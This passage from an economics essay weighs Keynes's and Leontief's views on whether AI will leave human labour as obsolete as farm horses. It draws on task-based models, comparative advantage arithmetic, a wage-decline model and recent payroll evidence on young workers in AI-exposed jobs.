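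Even if people use all these powers successfully, they mostly protect incomes, not the value of labour. A dividend or a benefit reaches people whether or not anyone wants to hire them, but it doesn't raise their marginal product. Similarly, feeding Leontief's horses at pasture would not have made them more useful to farmers. A minimum wage can raise the pay of workers who keep their jobs, but not what they add to output. Voters could preserve the value of some work by restricting the machines that compete with it, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee think they might, but the public would then give up some of the extra output that could have paid for transfers.

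Voters also cannot use national elections to claim a share of gains that arise abroad. In 1983 Leontief predicted that automation would erode poorer countries' low-wage advantage, and that industries that had moved there would tend to return to rich countries. A textile worker who lost a job this way could vote at home but not in the country where the machines and their owners were taxed.

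## Whether people will keep finding work that pays enough to live on

People would need dividends and transfers far less if they could keep earning a living from work. Keynes seems to have expected new uses for labour to make up for some of the work lost to machines, while Leontief expected the losses to outpace new uses permanently. Neither proved his case, but economists have since built models that show the conditions under which each would be right.

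### When new tasks keep pace with machines

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race Between Man and Machine* (2017), production consists of a range of tasks, ordered from old and simple to new and complex. People can do all of them, but machines can do only those below a certain point. Automation moves that point up and takes tasks away from people. Other inventions add new tasks at the top of the range, and these replace the oldest ones. Suppose there are 100 tasks and machines do 40. If engineers automate ten more, people have 50 left. If firms then create ten new tasks and drop the ten oldest, people have 60 again.

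Firms automate a task only if the machine is cheaper than the worker. Suppose a machine makes a part for $10, and a worker paid $120 a day makes ten parts, at $12 each. The firm buys the machine. But if displaced workers compete for jobs and the wage falls to $90, labour costs $9 a part. Automating more tasks of this kind is then no longer profitable, and inventors have more reason to look for new tasks that use the cheaper labour. In the model, this can bring automation and the creation of new tasks back into balance. After a chance burst of automation, employment and labour's share of income return to their old levels. If automation has become permanently easier, both settle at lower levels, but people still have work.

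That is close to what Keynes meant by a temporary phase. In the same model, Leontief is right if capital stays cheap enough relative to wages. Inventors then have too little reason to create tasks for people, and firms automate everything. Acemoglu and Restrepo compare this outcome to Leontief's "horse equilibrium". They accept in their plain-language summary, *The Race between man and machine* (2018), that new tasks need not appear as fast as machines take over old ones.

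The correction also works by making labour cheaper, so it helps workers only if they can live on the lower wage. If the machine's cost falls to $1 a part, the worker in the example has to accept less than $10 a day to compete.

Acemoglu and Restrepo answer Leontief by saying that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and complex tasks. They assume this in their model, but they also offer some evidence that new tasks have mattered. By their estimate, about 60 per cent of the roughly 50 million jobs America added between 1980 and 2015 were associated with faster growth in occupations that had new job titles. In 2000, for example, about 70 per cent of software developers had new titles. The link between new titles and job growth is a correlation, and the new titles may simply be a result of the growth. The evidence also comes from a period when a computer could rarely take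 on a new task until somebody had written a program for it.

AI makes the assumption harder to defend. It has now proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. That is new and complex work, and it leaves little of the exception Leontief made for creative imagination. AI is less reliable at controlling robots, so varied physical work is safer for now. Brynjolfsson and McAfee pointed out in 2015 that people, unlike horses, can own capital and vote. Those exceptions don't depend on what machines can do, but they protect incomes rather than jobs. If AI can learn a new task as quickly as a person can, there may be no period in which only people can do it.

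### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living

Many economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Producers who are worse at everything still gain by specialising in the work where their disadvantage is smallest. Econlib gives the example of a master weaver who does everything twice as fast as the apprentice but leaves the apprentice to wind the bobbins, because every hour the master spends winding is an hour away from the loom.

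Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft 50 contracts or check 500 invoices, while a clerk can draft one contract or check 20 invoices. The AI is 50 times as fast at contracts but only 25 times as fast at invoices, so the clerk should check invoices. An hour of the clerk's work then frees one twenty-fifth of an hour of AI time, enough to draft two more contracts. An employer will pay no more for the clerk's hour than the AI time it saves would cost. If AI time costs $200 an hour, the clerk can earn up to $8. If it falls to $20, the limit is 80 cents, which is too little to live on even though the clerk still has a comparative advantage in checking invoices.

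Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result for a whole economy in which AI can in principle do all valuable work. In that economy, workers end up earning no more than the value of the computing power needed to replace them. People may keep some jobs because the economy can grow without expanding that work, but the same limit applies to their pay. Restrepo suggests hospitality and crafts as possible examples. As computing power grows and the number of workers does not, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

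Workers who receive a share of income close to zero can still earn a decent wage if the economy is large enough. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Suppose a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what they used to produce. If that were more than they add to the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already arranges its workers so that no such move would raise output, so they must be adding at least as much where they are. This argument covers only total wages, so a worker whose rare skill AI can copy can still take a large pay cut.

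It also assumes that workers in the zone need nothing scarce except their own skill. Restrepo accepts that it fails if they also need other scarce resources, because they would have to compete with the AI economy for those. Horses had this problem, because a zone without tractors would have needed farmland, and farmers could make more from that land with tractors. People need land and energy too. Restrepo thinks AI would help to expand the supply of both, and that the combined total of wages and returns to such resources would still rise, but that gain might not reach a worker who owns no land.

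In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the gains to workers "much less assured". They note that Restrepo compares an economy without automation to one with full automation, but today's workers are already somewhere in between. They add that wages have tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks, and that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than their marginal product.

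Econlib concedes that cheap enough computing would pull wages down, but expects computing to stay scarce. It calculates that chips can become only about 140 times as dense before they reach the atomic limit. But that figure is a ratio of lengths, the 48-nanometre spacing on today's chips divided by the 0.34-nanometre width of a carbon atom. Shrinking a chip's parts in two dimensions would raise density by the square of that ratio, or nearly 20,000 times. Better software also makes AI cheaper, even if chips don't change. By the estimates Thompson and colleagues use, better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware. Thompson and colleagues expect both kinds of progress to reach limits eventually, and think people could remain cheaper than AI at many tasks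 for a long time.

Comparative advantage may not decide who does which task. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that its logic can fail when AI carries out several steps in a row. Suppose a person is better than the AI at the middle step of three, but handing the work over and back takes more time than the person saves. The firm will then leave all three steps to the AI.

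### How quickly wages could fall

A simple model shows how fast human productivity has to grow to keep wages from falling. People and robots make the same product. People working with equipment produce *A*ₕ*L*ᵃ*K*ₕ¹⁻ᵃ, where *L* is labour, *K*ₕ is the equipment they use and *A*ₕ is the productivity of human work. Robots produce *A*ᵣ*K*ᵣ without any labour. Investors move capital between the two until it earns the same return in both, and the wage is then proportional to

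*A*ₕ(*A*ₕ/*A*ᵣ)^((1−*a*)/*a*).

If *a* is two-thirds, a traditional figure, the exponent is one-half. Wages therefore grow at one and a half times the growth rate of *A*ₕ, minus half the growth rate of *A*ᵣ. With robot productivity growing at 10 per cent a year, this gives approximately:

| Growth of human productivity per year | Change in wages per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5% | Wages halve in 14 years |
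| 2% | −2% | Wages halve in 35 years |
| 3.3% | 0 | Wages stay level |
| 5% | +2.5% | Wages double in 28 years |

At 2 per cent, workers get better at their jobs every year and still lose pay, because investors buy robots instead of the equipment workers need. Equipment per worker shrinks by about 12 per cent a year. A worker who starts out earning four times the least a person can live on would fall to that minimum after about 70 years. Extra saving does not help, since the extra capital goes into robots too. Restrepo's imaginary zone would fail in this case, because people who moved there would need equipment that earns more elsewhere.

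Horses were probably closest to the no-growth case, since a horse could do much the same work in 1940 as in 1910. People have done far better because tools and education have made them more productive. For that to continue in this model, human productivity must grow at least a third as fast as robot productivity.

In the model, robots can make every product. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) also considers tasks that still require people. It treats labour income as a race between how fast the range of these tasks shrinks and how much AI helps the people doing them. Growth in the rest of the economy can also raise labour income. If the range of tasks shrinks by 10 per cent a year, while AI's help adds 6 per cent to labour income and the rest of the economy adds 1 per cent, labour income falls by about 3 per cent a year. Keynes described a similar race between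 saving labour and finding new uses for it, and in both cases the outcome depends on rates that theory cannot determine.

### Are people really like horses?

For a long time, new machines created work for horses as well as taking it away. Railways put most long-distance coaches in England out of business, but horses still carried passengers and goods to and from the stations. Early tractors could plough, but they were poor substitutes for horses because they were too large to work among growing crops. From 1924, a general-purpose tractor could do that work too.

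A machine can therefore improve steadily for decades without reducing demand for the workers it will eventually replace. Demand falls once the machine can do nearly everything they do, though the fall may be gradual. The number of horses and mules on American farms collapsed over about forty years. DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey, who puts the number at 26.5 million in 1915 and 700,000 a century later. Her starting figure is somewhat above the census counts of 1910 and 1920, but the difference is small compared with the decline. Lowrey asks workers whether they are more like coal or horses. Steam engines increased demand for coal by making it more useful, whereas tractors made horses less useful.

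One argument that workers will be like coal rather than horses is that AI's lead over people varies widely from task to task, while engines beat horses by a similar margin at almost everything. Uneven advantages allow people and AI to specialise, but a machine can still replace a worker if it is cheaper at every task, however much its lead varies. A better argument is that people, unlike horses, can learn to use the new machines, as a farmhand can learn to drive a tractor. How much this helps depends on whether the machines still need people to operate them.

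People also decide what to buy, and they may want to buy from other people. Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, asks where customers spend the money they save when AI makes something cheaper. Americans have moved most of their spending from goods to services since 1929, and workers receive a larger share of the value of services than of goods. Albrecht cites research attributing more than three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes rather than changing prices, so people seem to choose services as they get richer. This evidence is limited because, for most of the period, only people could provide many of these services. Someone who spends more on health care may want better health and not care whether a nurse or a machine provides the care.

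Albrecht defines the horse outcome as exactly zero demand for human labour, with no human work anywhere in the supply chain of anything people buy. He supposes that AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy and that the other 15 per cent of spending goes to things like elder care and live performance, in which labour accounts for at least 30 per cent of the value. Labour would still receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent, of all income.

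This argument answers the claim that demand for labour will disappear, but not the claim that wages will fall below what people need to live on. Leontief's argument requires only the second claim. By Albrecht's definition, demand for horses' labour did not disappear either, since farms still had three million horses and mules in 1959. If labour now receives 60 per cent of income, a fall to 4.5 per cent would cut total pay by more than 90 per cent unless output grew. Albrecht rightly says that a smaller share of a larger economy can be worth more, but output would have to grow more than thirteenfold for total pay to recover. That would take about 27 years at 10 per cent growth and almost 90 years at 3 per cent. The figures of 15 and 30 per cent are also assumptions, and pay in the remaining jobs could be very low if everybody else applied for them.

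### How much human contact is worth

Thompson and colleagues think some work is valuable because a person does it. Their example is sport, where spectators care about human struggle and achievement, so a robot that ran faster than any athlete would not replace the athlete. If buyers accept no substitute for a person, the cost of computing no longer limits the wage, and pay could rise as the buyers get richer.

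Restrepo doubts that customers will insist on a human in many jobs. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human one. He also asks whether parents would refuse a better AI doctor for their sick child because it lacked a human touch. Most surely would not. Human contact probably protects work where customers want the relationship itself, but much less where they mainly want a result.

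Albrecht reports experiments in which exclusive ownership raised an artwork's value by 44 per cent if a person had made it and by 21 per cent if AI had. This suggests a real preference for human work, but it does not show how many people would keep paying for it if AI offered something much cheaper or better. The economist Philip Trammell, whose objections Albrecht discusses, expects the preference to matter less as AI invents new products. He compares human work to the original Coca-Cola, which once had half of the soda market and now has less than a fifth, although many people still like it. People also have limited time, and going to a live concert leaves less of it for whatever AI has to offer.

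### Evidence from the job market

So far AI has changed many jobs without removing them. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said about ten years ago that hospitals should stop training radiologists. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, they compare them with the patient's history, judge how urgent the case is and explain the results. An ageing population also needs more scans, so the shortage is not evidence that AI created the demand.

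In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyse American payroll records up to June 2026 and find no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

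The 19 per cent figure combines a fall of about 11 per cent in this age group's employment in the most exposed occupations with a rise of about 10 per cent in the least exposed, both between November 2022 and June 2026. Most of the change came from less hiring rather than more departures, and the change was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mainly helped workers, employment was flat or rising.

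Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they allow for education. Some of the differences began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. Brookings describes research on AI and jobs as still at an early stage.

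Even a proven effect of this size would fit both Keynes and Leontief. Both expected machines to displace workers, but they disagreed about what would happen next. To judge which was right, researchers would need to know whether the young people who were not hired found other work, and what it paid. The payroll figures show little change in base pay, but they cover only people who have jobs. The absence of widespread job losses does not settle the question either, since the number of farm horses was still rising in 1910, after the first petrol tractors had appeared. Keynes's view would gain support if the gap closed while AI kept improving, and Leontief's would if the gap spread to experienced workers and their pay began to fall.
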